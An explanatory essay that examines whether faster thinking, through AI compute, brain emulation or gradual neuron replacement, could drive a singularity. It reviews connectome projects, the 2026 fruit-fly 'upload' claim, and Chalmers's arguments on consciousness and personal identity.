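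Drugs and genetic changes would have to work within these limits. Stimulants such as caffeine shorten reaction times slightly, mostly in tired people. Hutter thinks that physical and biological limits probably rule out a singularity based on drugs and genetic engineering. Neural tissue grown in a laboratory would escape some of the constraints, since it wouldn't have to fit into a skull and engineers could cool it. It might also not need to keep the brain's usual pace, because it has no muscles. Jiang cites a suggestion by the neuroscientist György Buzsáki that muscles help to set that pace, because commands have to reach them within a certain time. But the tissue would still use the same membranes and synapses, so it might become a few times faster than a brain, not thousands of times.

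Kurzweil is therefore probably right that very large gains in serial speed need nonbiological material. His case is weaker if the aim is better thinking. Hutter notes that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. Evolution has thus already found large improvements that didn't depend on speed, and people may be able to find more.

Thinking about several things at once would be one possible improvement. Zheng and Meister point out that the eye and the visual cortex process thousands of signals in parallel, while conscious thought seems to handle one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Zheng and Meister suggest that this limit may be a legacy of simple animals that used their brains to find food and could move in only one direction at a time. Meister told Scientific American that nobody really knows why people can't have 1,000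 thoughts in parallel. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador added that neural engineering may never get past the limit. He could be right, but slow neurons don't explain the limit, since the visual cortex processes signals in parallel using the same kind of neurons.

### Walsh's dog

Zheng and Meister write that machines will excel at every human task "simply because their computing power doubles every two years". Walsh rejects this kind of reasoning. He adapts an example from Vinge to argue that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and he doubts that a higher clock speed could replace them. In 2016 he nevertheless expected machines to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years, but he thought an intelligence explosion was improbable.

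A dog cannot represent the rules of chess, so extra time does not help it play. The example is less convincing when applied to a machine that can already do a task to some extent, because such a machine can use extra computing in at least three ways.

Hutter notes that many AI algorithms give better results the longer they run, and that some can in principle find the best possible answer to a well-defined problem such as a chess position. But he says that in more realistic problems, particularly those that involve learning, many algorithms stop improving well before they reach the best possible answer.

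A computer can use its speed to practise. DeepMind's program AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many. This answers Walsh's doubt about experience in the case of chess, because a computer can generate its own games, but not in the case of how patients respond to a new drug, which a computer can't learn by practising alone.

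It can also run copies. Once developers have trained one capable system, they can run thousands of them for the cost of the computers.

All three mostly need more computing rather than faster computing, because a machine can examine different moves, play different games and run different copies at the same time. Kurzweil's price-performance trend is therefore more relevant to the quality of machine thought than to its speed. Walsh grants that cheaper computing has helped AI by letting it learn from larger data sets.

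Extra computing can improve a language model's answers even after training. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model R1-Zero solved 71 percent of the problems on a mathematics exam for American school students when it answered each question once. When the researchers let it answer 64 times and took the most common answer, the score rose to 86.7 percent. Errors fell by more than half, but each doubling of the computing removed, on average, only about an eighth of the remaining errors. Later models do much better on such exams, so this result is useful only for measuring what extra attempts add.

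Longer reasoning helps some models. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues added the word "Wait" whenever their model tried to stop reasoning, and its score on an exam rose from 50 to 57 percent. But in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning made models worse at some tasks, such as simple counting problems with distracting details. If a model starts from a wrong interpretation of a problem, more reasoning can add to the error.

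The difference between faster and better thinking matters in research, where choosing the right problem is often harder than solving it. If the AI agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test had run a thousand times faster, they would only have produced the same rejected results sooner. A thousand attempts would have helped only if someone could tell which were good.

### Delays that thinking can't shorten

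Hutter points out that, to a thinker, being sped up is the same as everything else slowing down. The thinker has more time to reflect on each observation but has to wait longer for the next one. Kevin Kelly made a similar objection in a 2008 article that *Think Twice* (2013) quotes at length. He used "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence can solve problems without work in the physical world. However clever physicists become, they still have to build a collider to find out how some particles behave, and biologists can't speed up a cell's metabolism at will.

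Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks applies here. If a tenth of a ten-year project is spent waiting for experiments, a researcher who thinks a million times faster can do the other nine years' work in less than five minutes, but the project still takes just over a year. Thinking a billion times faster would save her less than five more minutes.

The same kind of delay has a larger effect on the speed explosion, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last. Suppose the first doubling again takes two years, but a tenth of that is waiting for factories and tests. The thinking takes 1.8 years for the first doubling, 0.9 for the second and 0.45 for the third, while the waiting takes 0.2 years every time. Doubling number n then takes

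0.2 + 1.8 / 2^(n − 1) years

| Doubling | Time without any waiting | Time with 0.2 years of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 1.1 years |
| 3 | 6 months | 0.65 years |
| 4 | 3 months | 0.43 years |
| 10 | 34 hours | 0.204 years |
| 20 | 2 minutes | 0.200 years |

After a few doublings, nearly all the time is spent waiting rather than thinking. Each doubling then takes about ten weeks, however fast the machines become, so their speed grows at an ordinary exponential rate. After four years, when the original series reaches infinity, this one has completed three doublings, and the machines are eight times as fast as at the start.

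The delay rules out an infinite explosion, but ordinary exponential growth can still be very fast. Five doublings a year would make machines 32 times faster every year, far beyond anything in the history of computing, and the change could feel like an explosion to the people living through it.

*Think Twice* replies to Kelly that researchers could shorten the delays by running experiments faster, running many at once, designing them more efficiently and choosing the most informative ones. A sufficiently intelligent machine might learn from ten experiments what people would need a thousand to discover. The article also argues that people have often had everything they needed for an invention except the idea. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have built hot-air balloons, but as far as anyone knows, nobody flew in one until 1783. This is a fair point, although such examples are easier to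 find in hindsight, and even a good idea for a balloon has to be tested in flight.

If the delays keep shrinking, the number of doublings can still reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose that in the example, the wait falls by a tenth with each doubling, from 0.2 years to 0.18, then 0.162 and so on. The waits then add up to two years and the thinking to 3.6, so infinitely many doublings fit into 5.6 years. Delays turn the explosion into exponential growth only if they can't fall below some minimum.

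Every physical process has such a minimum, but it differs greatly between fields. A program that tests another program may need only seconds. An advanced chip takes about three months to manufacture, though engineers might shorten that considerably with better machines. Running experiments side by side doesn't help when each one depends on the result of the last. Twelve such experiments that each take a month will take a year, however many benches the laboratory has. Research on ageing, which Kurzweil and Minsky hope will make lives much longer, may have the longest delays. Researchers would have to wait seventy years to learn whether a treatment lets sixty-year-olds reach 130, unless they find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result.

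## Whether neurons can be replaced by working substitutes

Running a human mind at electronic speed would require circuits that can do what neurons do. People who hope to replace neurons propose either copying a brain into a computer all at once (whole brain emulation) or exchanging its neurons for artificial parts a few at a time (gradual replacement). As of late 2026 nobody has completed either for any animal, but there is now a good deal of evidence about how hard each would be.

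### From a brain to a working model

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described emulation in detail in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). They divided the work into three stages:

1. Scan: preserve a brain and take pictures detailed enough to show its neurons and synapses.
2. Translate: turn the pictures into a model by tracing each neuron, finding its connections and working out how it behaves.
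3. Run: simulate the model on a computer, with a real or virtual body to supply its senses and carry out its movements.

The scan destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres (billionths of a metre) thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which.

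Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) review developments since the roadmap in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They add recording neurons in living animals to the list of tasks, because dead tissue doesn't show how its cells behaved. They also keep the roadmap's distinction between a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, and an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate her style well. But if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

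### Wiring diagrams so far

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's whole brain. The largest comparable mammalian project, MICrONS, covers a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. Its researchers first recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the mouse's neurons while it was awake, so they can compare what the cells did with how they were connected. A group from Harvard and Google has also scanned about a cubic millimetre of human cortex removed during epilepsy surgery.

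| Tissue | Neurons | Synapses | Share of the brain | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly, 2024 | 139,255 | over 50 million | all | complete |
| Mouse, 2025 | about 120,000 | 523 million | 0.2% | about 1,700 output fibres |
| Human, 2024 | about 16,000 cells | 150 million | 0.00007% | 104 cells |

Software produced the mouse and human synapse counts, and people have checked only a small part of either map. Proofreading a fly neuron took about 11 hours in 2018, but only 19 minutes in the later FlyWire project. Human neurons are larger and more tangled, and each took experts more than three and a half hours. At that rate, proofreading all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 150 million people a full working year.

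Scanning a whole brain would also be a huge task. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 electron microscopes would need a decade to image one human brain. A current project plans to image 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in five years with two advanced microscopes. At that rate, imaging a whole mouse brain in the same time would take about 90 such microscopes, though Zanichelli and colleagues put the number at 40 to 50.

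### What a wiring diagram leaves out

An electron microscope shows a synapse's position and size, but very little of its chemistry. A connectome therefore doesn't directly give the strength of each synapse, or the mix of ion channels that determines when a neuron fires. It also leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond, and plasticity, the way synapses change with experience. In 1986, biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Forty years later, the best models reproduce only some of its behaviours.

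Recordings from living animals could fill many of these gaps, but nobody has recorded every spike from even 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain. In mice, researchers can record up to a million neurons at once, but only at two images a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues think a recording this complete will never be feasible for the human brain.

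Emulating a particular person would therefore require working out how their neurons behave from the neurons' shape and chemistry. There is some evidence that this is possible. Holler and colleagues (2021) found that the size of a synapse in slices of mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. Researchers can also swell brain tissue until its synapses are visible under a light microscope, and label some twenty kinds of protein in the same sample. The plan is to learn the rules linking structure to behavior in worms, flies and young fish, where predictions can be checked against recordings, and then apply them to larger brains, though nobody yet knows how well they will carry over.

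A simple model based on the wiring of a fly's brain can predict many experimental results. Shiu and colleagues (2024) modeled about 127,400 of the fly's neurons. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has added, and fires when the total passes a threshold. They based the strength of each connection on the number of synapses in the connectome, multiplied by a single number for the whole brain, which they adjusted to fit one feeding circuit. The model got 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions right, which is impressive with only one number to adjust. But the tests mostly concerned feeding and grooming, and unlike a living brain, the model can't learn and its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them.

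### The fly "upload" of 2026

In March 2026 the head of the startup Eon Systems announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the claim, which came with a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding beside a flickering digital brain. The company more modestly called the fly "still very much a work-in-progress" in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026).

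Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how the system works. Eon connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model to NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body that other researchers had built. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, then the program converts the activity of a few hand-picked output neurons into a command such as "walk forward" or "groom". Ready-made controllers for walking and grooming then move the body. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this, and Eon simulated none of them. A short script that made the fly groom when dusty, eat when it found sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video.

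In *The digital sphinx*, researchers at the University of Washington connected a model of the worm's nervous system to the virtual fly body through a network trained by trial and error, and got the fly to walk. Worms have no legs, so good walking is poor evidence that a model contains the right brain. One of the paper's reviewers replied that the result may not be entirely meaningless, since worms and flies both move by means of rhythmic signals. Another wanted the experiment repeated with the worm's connections shuffled, to show whether its wiring contributed anything. Eon's system was built differently, so the experiment doesn't show exactly what Eon's brain model contributes.

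Even Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, was unhappy with Eon's announcement and responded by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success. Eon connected a model of a whole fly brain to a body in a working loop, which is useful engineering, but it didn't emulate a fly.

### Simulations of mouse and human brains

Larger simulations exist, but they rest on much less data about real connections.

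| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Detail of each neuron | Computer time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 to 10 million | 26 billion | many compartments | 32 seconds |
| Human cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | a single point | 578 seconds |
| Whole human brain, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | a single point | 65 to 119 seconds |

The mouse model ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. It has nine million neurons according to the paper's title, *Microscopic-Level Mouse Whole Cortex Simulation Composed of 9 Million Biophysical Neurons* (Brain/MINDS, 2025), and almost ten million according to UEC (2025), the Tokyo university that led the work with the Allen Institute in Seattle. Simulating one day of the cortex's activity would take a month, based on the timing in Liarokapis's *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025). Each neuron is modeled as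 a branching tree of compartments with their own voltages, so signals can interact within a branch before they reach the cell body. But the team built the model from databases of cell types and connections (GeekWire, 2025), so it represents mouse cortex in general and doesn't contain any particular mouse's memories.

The human models use far simpler neurons. In the whole-brain model, Lu and colleagues estimated the connections from medical scans and gave each cortical neuron about 1,000 incoming synapses, roughly a tenth of the real number. They tuned the model until its activity resembled the activity in brain scans of people looking at pictures. The model shows that a computer can simulate 86 billion simple units, but not that those units do what a brain does.

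None of these three models runs as fast as living tissue, but some smaller ones do. Heittmann and colleagues (2022) simulated a patch of cortex with about 80,000 simple neurons four times faster than real time. BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University, has 512 neurons made from physical circuits, which run about a thousand times faster than living neurons. These results support Kurzweil's claim that electronic versions of neurons could be very fast, at least if simple ones are good enough. Nobody has reached such speeds in a model the size of a mammal's brain.

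Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a human emulation would need between 10^15 and 10^30 calculations a second, depending on how much biological detail matters. The largest AI computing clusters can in theory do about 10^20 simple calculations a second, which is more than enough for the low estimate but only a ten-billionth of the high one. If price-performance doubled every sixteen months, it would take 66 years to improve by a factor of 10^15, the gap between the two estimates.

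Memory and the links between chips also limit large models more than calculations per second do, because a simulated spike has to reach thousands of other neurons, often on other chips. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed of those links has grown only 1.4-fold. Over ten years, processors would become about 240 times faster and the links about five times faster. A curve of calculations per dollar therefore overstates how quickly emulation becomes affordable.

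### Imitating one neuron

How detailed a substitute must be depends partly on what a single neuron does. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London fed random spikes into the synapses of a detailed computer model of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, and trained artificial neural networks to predict the model's output to the nearest millisecond. A good match required a network with five to eight layers. One version had seven layers of 128 units, so it used about 900 artificial units to imitate one neuron. When they removed one type of receptor from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, which suggests that much of the complexity came from how that receptor makes signals interact in the cell's branches.

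These numbers partly reflect the kind of network used. Spieler and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, matched the same cell with fewer than ten thousand adjustable parameters, where the earlier networks had needed millions, by giving their unit slowly fading memories like those of real neurons. A cortical neuron's signalling may therefore take fairly little computation to imitate once someone finds the right design. However, both groups imitated a computer model of the cell that left out most of its chemistry and all of its learning.

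Moravec's estimate amounts to 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, but even the simplest spiking units for imitating a neuron need about 4,000 to 40,000 calculations a second, and a unit with realistic ion channels may need a million. His shortcut of imitating whole groups of neurons would be of little use to someone who wants to replace her neurons individually.

### Devices that do part of the nervous system's work

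Cochlear implants are the most successful neural prostheses, and more than a million people have received one. In a healthy inner ear, about 3,500 hair cells turn vibrations into signals for the auditory nerve. An implant bypasses these cells with a processor that divides sound into frequency bands and stimulates the nerve directly, usually through 12 to 22 electrodes. Holden and colleagues (2013) followed 114 adults who had become deaf after learning to speak. Within two years of surgery, they recognised about 60 percent of single words on average, with individual scores from under 5 to nearly 90 percent. The benefit is clear even though the study had no untreated group, because deafness of this kind doesn't go away by itself.

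The implant's few electrodes can do a useful part of the work of thousands of cells, so a substitute evidently doesn't have to be exact if the brain can learn to interpret it. But that learning happens in the neurons that remain, which limits what we can infer from the implant about replacing the brain. If those neurons were replaced as well, the new parts would have to do the adapting.

Memory prostheses work in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form new memories. Hampson and colleagues (2018) tested one on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there for medical reasons. The patients saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. The researchers used trials in which a patient remembered correctly to train a computer model to predict firing patterns in one part of the hippocampus from activity in another. When they stimulated the hippocampus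 with the predicted patterns, performance improved by about 37 percent.

A later test had more mixed results. Roeder and colleagues (2024) gave 14 epilepsy patients fixed patterns of stimulation meant to help them remember particular categories of picture. Memory changed significantly in 22 percent of the combinations of patient and category, with about two improvements for every decline. Among patients with poor memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, there were more than four improvements for every decline. In both studies the device stimulated a hippocampus that was still forming the memories, so neither shows that a machine can replace it.

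The closest thing to replacing a single neuron is an experiment on lobsters, in which a small circuit of nerve cells controls the rhythm of the stomach. Szücs and colleagues (2000) built an electronic neuron that produced bursts of spikes similar to those of the living cells. They connected it in both directions to cells from the circuit after its rhythm had broken down, and the combined circuit recovered its normal rhythm. This is evidence that living neurons can work with an artificial one, although the circuit is tiny, its cells are large and well understood, and it does one repetitive job.

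Doing the same in a human cortex would be much harder. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons and 164 trillion synapses, or roughly 10,000 per neuron. A replacement for an average neuron would have to detect signals at thousands of points and deliver its own at thousands more, often by releasing the right chemical. It would also have to strengthen some connections and weaken others as the person learned. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, about a tenth of the number needed to record each input of one such neuron separately. Designers might need far fewer contacts if many inputs can share one. Nobody has yet replaced a neuron in a mammal's brain with a part that does everything the neuron did.

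### Kurzweil's forecasts and reasons to expect faster progress

Kurzweil expected complete maps of the human brain by the end of 2030, and workable nanobots in its capillaries by about the same time. Neither date has passed, but he will very probably be wrong about both.

On brain mapping, he could fairly answer that people also mocked the genome project when it was a ten-thousandth complete. The human brain is roughly 1.2 million times larger than the cubic millimetre scanned so far. If the scanned volume doubled every year from 2024, it would reach a whole brain around 2044. For the scan to finish by 2030, the volume would have to grow about tenfold every year, and nobody could proofread the result at anything like today's pace.

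Nanobots are further behind. The closest device so far may be one that Yadav and colleagues described in 2025. They attached light-powered electronics smaller than a cell to immune cells and injected them into mice. The cells carried the electronics through the blood to an inflamed part of the brain, where the devices could stimulate nearby neurons. This is close to Kurzweil's idea of reaching the brain without surgery, but he wanted billions of robots that also read neurons and communicate with one another, which these devices don't do.

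Optimists have good reasons to expect mapping to speed up. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the newest AI methods make at most a tenth as many errors of some important kinds as earlier methods, which should make it affordable to proofread whole cubic millimetres of mammalian brain. The research organisation E11 Bio marks neurons with different combinations of 18 proteins, so that software can recognise pieces of the same cell across a gap. In a small piece of mouse brain, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so more money and staff could make a large difference. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* expects the methods to scale to mice and humans, given "an enormous investment".

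*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) forecasts that the cost of mapping a neuron will fall from about 16,000 dollars in 1986 to about 1 dollar by 2030, when a human connectome would cost about 100 billion dollars. Recent fish projects cost about 100 dollars per neuron. The cost had therefore halved about every five years since 1986, and would now have to halve every nine months to meet the forecast. That is much faster than the past trend, but AI might make it possible, since most of the cost is human labour that software could replace.

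Cheaper maps would also leave in place the main barrier to better models, which, according to the same summary, is a lack of good experimental data, ahead of hardware and algorithms. AI can trace neurons in images quickly, but researchers still have to record living cells to find out how they behave, and they can't observe an animal learning any faster than it learns. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that such a simulation is "likely a few decades" away. That would be far too late for Kurzweil's timetable, but well within the centuries that Chalmers allows.

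## Whether consciousness and the person would survive replacement

In *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon replacing a patient's whole brain while the patient is awake. The surgeon measures a few neurons and builds a simulation that predicts exactly when they will fire. The simulation then takes over their output. Moravec argued that the patient would feel no difference, because the rest of the brain would work with the simulation just as it had worked with the living cells. The surgeon repeats this until the skull is empty and the mind, according to Moravec, has moved to a machine.

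Mark Gubrud, who writes about emerging technologies, objects that people can die without noticing. If a bomb destroyed a woman's brain faster than its cells could signal to one another, she wouldn't notice. A defender of replacement can answer that the bomb leaves nobody behind, while the operation ends with someone who says she feels fine. But even if the operation works perfectly, the speaker could be a machine that feels nothing, or a conscious copy of the patient rather than the patient herself.

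### Chalmers's gradual replacement argument

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argued that consciousness would survive. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the pain of a headache. He began by defining what the substitutes have to preserve, which he calls functional organisation. It consists of:

1. a number of parts
2. the states that each part can be in
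3. rules for how each part's next state depends on inputs and on the previous states of all the parts, and for how the system's outputs depend on those states

Chalmers defends the principle of organisational invariance, which holds that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences of exactly the same kind. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they have the same organisation and are in corresponding states, whatever their parts are made of. The states have to correspond because a sleeping twin might share someone's organisation but wouldn't share their experiences. The organisation must also be described in enough detail to determine how the system would behave, which for a brain probably means neuron by neuron.

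Chalmers argues for the principle by supposing that it is false and that a silicon isomorph of himself, called Robot, feels nothing. A surgeon could turn Chalmers into a system like Robot in very small steps. She first replaces one neuron with a chip that receives and sends the same electrical and chemical signals. When she replaces the neuron next to it, the two chips can exchange digital signals, so the system needs chemistry only where chips meet living cells. She continues until she has replaced every neuron. All the systems in the series have the same organisation and behave the same way. Chalmers imagines each of them at a basketball game with a headache, admiring the players' bright red and yellow uniforms. The first system has vivid experiences, and the last, by assumption, has none.

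Consciousness might vanish suddenly partway through the replacement. Replacing a single neuron would then switch off a whole field of experience, and a surgeon could turn it on and off by swapping that neuron. If she replaced the neuron piece by piece, the loss might depend on a few molecules. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump. Small causes sometimes have large effects, but the effects still pass through intermediate values, so in such a case consciousness would fade rapidly rather than vanish suddenly.

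Consciousness might instead fade gradually. Chalmers gives the name Joe to a system halfway through the series. Joe sees tepid pink but says he sees bright red, and he complains of a throbbing headache when he feels only a twinge. People's experiences also fade when they fall asleep, but their abilities fade too, and they don't insist they are wide awake. Joe still reasons well and can tell similar shades apart. He would be a rational, conscious being who was wrong about nearly everything he felt and had no way of finding out.

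Chalmers finds both possibilities much less plausible than the third, that consciousness stays throughout. If it does, Robot is conscious after all.

This doesn't show that Robot's experiences are the same as Chalmers's, since Robot might see blue where Chalmers sees red. To rule that out, Chalmers divides the series into tenths. Ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue, so two neighbouring systems must differ noticeably in experience although they differ in at most a tenth of their parts. A surgeon could install the silicon version of that tenth in the first system's head as a backup circuit, with a switch. Each time she flipped the switch, the colour the person experienced when looking at an apple would change, but he would notice nothing, because both circuits perform the same function. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than the case of Joe.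 He adds that the molecules in a living brain change constantly while its neurons keep their functions, so if a change of material could alter experience unnoticed, this might already be happening to everyone.

Chalmers thinks that someone could in principle carry out this experiment, and that the evidence would be hard to dispute once the subject reported no change. The evidence would be weaker than he suggests, because the report depends on functional organisation, which the switch doesn't alter. The subject would say the same thing whether or not his experiences had changed. The argument relies on how implausible it is that the subject could be so wrong about his own experiences, and the experiment can't make that mistake any less plausible.

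### Objections and replies

A biological theorist can accept that Joe is possible. He seems absurd because rational, conscious beings are generally right about what they feel, but all the evidence for this comes from people with living brains. If living tissue produces both experiences and judgements about them, the two will normally agree. If chips reproduced only the judgements, that agreement would fail. Someone who doubts Robot's sincere claim to be conscious has no obvious reason to trust Joe's claims.

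Chalmers considers real patients who are probably blind but believe they can see, and answers that their reasoning is impaired, while Joe's is as good as anyone's. This shows that Joe differs from those patients, but a biological theorist's explanation of his mistake doesn't depend on impaired reasoning. She thinks Joe is mistaken because he has lost the tissue that produced his experiences.

John Searle suggested that the patient might know she was going blind and silently panic while hearing her own voice describe a red object. Chalmers has a stronger reply to this case. New beliefs and panic would need some physical process to support them, but the remaining neurons and the chips are all doing what they would have done anyway.

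The surgeon could also replace the neurons with tiny people who follow the same rules. They could gradually combine their jobs until one clerk did everything by updating written records. Chalmers accepts that, by his argument, the whole system would still be conscious, although the clerk wouldn't share its experiences. Many people will find this as hard to believe as Joe. Chalmers replies to similar cases that it is just as strange for a mass of neurons to produce consciousness, and yet it happens. But if strangeness is such weak evidence against a conclusion, the strangeness of Joe is weaker evidence too. Chalmers can still appeal to the link between experience and judgement that people constantly observe in themselves.

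Another objection is that perfect substitutes may be impossible. Chalmers answers that if silicon can't do what neurons do, there are no silicon isomorphs, and his principle doesn't apply to silicon systems. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the principle is compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons, glia (the brain's other main cells) and similar materials can have the required organisation. The principle could therefore be true without helping someone who wanted to leave her biological brain.

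Real substitutes would be approximate. In his reply to the commentators on his singularity article, Chalmers wrote that an upload needs to match the brain only to within roughly the level of the brain's ordinary background noise. This standard is sensible because a person's own neurons vary from moment to moment. But engineers would need to know which differences are only noise, and Chirimuuta and her critics disagree about how much of the brain's chemistry a copy could leave out.

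Schneider and Mandik (2018), in *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future*, question whether a silicon isomorph is possible for another reason. If silicon can't support consciousness, they argue, a patient with a silicon part should show signs of the loss, as some people do after brain injuries. They call this a "substitution failure". Years of such failures would be some evidence against silicon, though engineers might have overlooked a feature of the original cells. Success would be much weaker evidence for silicon, because a chip that sent the same signals as the old cells would leave the patient's behaviour unchanged, whatever she felt.

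### Exact substitutes and faster ones

Chalmers's argument requires substitutes that behave exactly like neurons, which wouldn't let people think faster. It is easy to shift from exact substitutes to improved ones without noticing. Kurzweil's version of the thought experiment begins with "functionally equivalent" parts and goes on to parts that are "perhaps improved". In the lecture *Survival, AI, and cognitive enhancement*, the philosopher Jeff Speaks imagines silicon devices that do the same things as neurons, only more quickly. But part of a neuron's job is to fire at the right time, so a device that fires early isn't doing the same thing. The two cases below follow from Chalmers's definition, though he doesn't give them himself.

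Suppose a neuron receives one signal from another region of the brain and a second signal by a different route. Both take 20 milliseconds to arrive, and each raises the neuron's voltage by 60 percent of the amount it needs to fire, so together they make it fire. A surgeon then replaces the region with a chip that responds almost instantly. The chip's signal arrives nearly 20 milliseconds before the other one, and its effect fades in the meantime. If the effect shrinks to 37 percent of its size every 10 milliseconds, only about 8 percentage points of the original 60 remain when the other signal arrives. The total is 68 percent, so the neuron does not fire. Learning would also change, because many synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on which of two spikes comes first.

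The chip could wait 20 milliseconds before answering. It would then be an exact substitute, and Chalmers's argument would apply, but the person wouldn't think any faster. The chip could instead use the time for extra work and give a better answer at the usual moment. That might help her, but the chip still wouldn't be an exact substitute, because its answer would be different.

Speeding up one region therefore requires the further premise that consciousness survives the changes in organisation that the faster part causes. This is plausible for small changes. Cochlear implants send the brain signals quite unlike those of a healthy ear, and their users remain conscious. But Chalmers's argument can't support the premise. Joe's case is implausible because his experiences fade while his thinking stays the same. If a person's thinking changes too, her experiences might fade, as they do when she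 falls asleep, without her being strangely mistaken about them.

Suppose that every part of an artificial brain, and every connection between the parts, runs a thousand times faster. Signals still arrive in the same order and with the same relative timing. Chalmers defines organisation by how each state depends on previous states, regardless of how long any state lasts, so the fast brain has the same organisation as the slow one. The argument about the clerk similarly implies that the system would still be conscious if it ran extremely slowly. If he needed one second to update each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, updating them all once would take about three million years.

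The claim that consciousness would survive a uniform speed-up assumes that it doesn't depend on how long brain processes actually take. Seth gives reasons to doubt this. One could also define isomorphs more strictly, requiring them to be in corresponding states at the same clock times, which would exclude the fast brain. A functionalist could defend the assumption by adapting the replacement argument. Speeding up the whole brain by 1 percent at a time would make it a million times faster in about 1,400 steps. If consciousness faded along the way, the person would again be badly wrong about her experiences although her reasoning hadn't changed.

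This works only if her surroundings speed up too, so she would need a simulated world that ran as fast as she did. Otherwise, as Hutter noted, everything around her would seem to slow down. She would presumably still be conscious, at least for a while, but her life would feel nothing like it did before.

The conversion also has to happen in the right order. A brain made half of slow neurons and half of fast chips would have the same timing problem as a brain with a single fast region, but on a far larger scale. Surgeons could avoid this by installing chips that run at the speed of neurons, then speeding them all up together once no neurons were left. In Speaks's lecture, a woman called Maria follows roughly this order and notices no gain in speed until all her neurons are gone. The desire to think faster would therefore give her a reason to begin only if she planned to replace every neuron.

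### BioDave, DigiDave and the two Rays

Someone with an artificial brain could be conscious and still not be the original person, as Chalmers's example of a molecule-for-molecule twin shows. Chalmers gives one argument that uploading would kill the original person and another that the person would survive.

In the argument against survival, a machine copies Dave's brain into a computer without damaging it. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural to say that BioDave is Dave and keeps his possessions and friends, while DigiDave is a copy. The argument then runs as follows:

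1. If Dave's brain survives the upload, DigiDave isn't Dave.
2. If DigiDave isn't Dave when the brain survives, he isn't Dave when the procedure destroys it.
3. Therefore, DigiDave isn't Dave when the procedure destroys the brain.

In the gradual-replacement argument for survival, surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same work. He is surely still Dave after the first month, and each month's Dave seems to be the same person as the previous month's. If a is b and b is c, then a is c, so the wholly artificial Dave after 100 months is the original Dave. Anyone who denies this would have to say that some small replacement kills him or, if the surgeons replaced one neuron at a time, that replacing a single neuron can kill a person.

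Chalmers notes that this argument resembles the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, which appears to prove that a single grain is a heap. The argument about consciousness avoids this problem because Chalmers has a separate reason to reject the middle cases, which is that someone like Joe would be badly mistaken about his own experiences. But Dave might survive to a slightly smaller degree each month without being mistaken about anything he felt. Chalmers replies that the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might then be gradually killing us too. He also suggests keeping Dave awake throughout, so that his stream of consciousness is never broken. He considers this an extremely strong reason to say that the same person continues.

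Kurzweil is less confident that a person would survive replacement than his forecasts might suggest. He imagines that someone scans his brain while he sleeps and creates a new Ray with all his memories. The old Ray then learns that nobody needs his old brain any more. He might wish the new Ray well, but he would conclude that the new Ray was somebody else, because he was still there himself. Kurzweil argues that gradual replacement ends with the same result as copying him and then destroying the original, even though there is only ever one Ray and his friends still recognise him. In his view, the apparent survival of one Ray "is really the creation of new Ray and the termination of old Ray". He then points out that the particles in our bodies are always being exchanged as well, and he leaves the puzzle unsolved.

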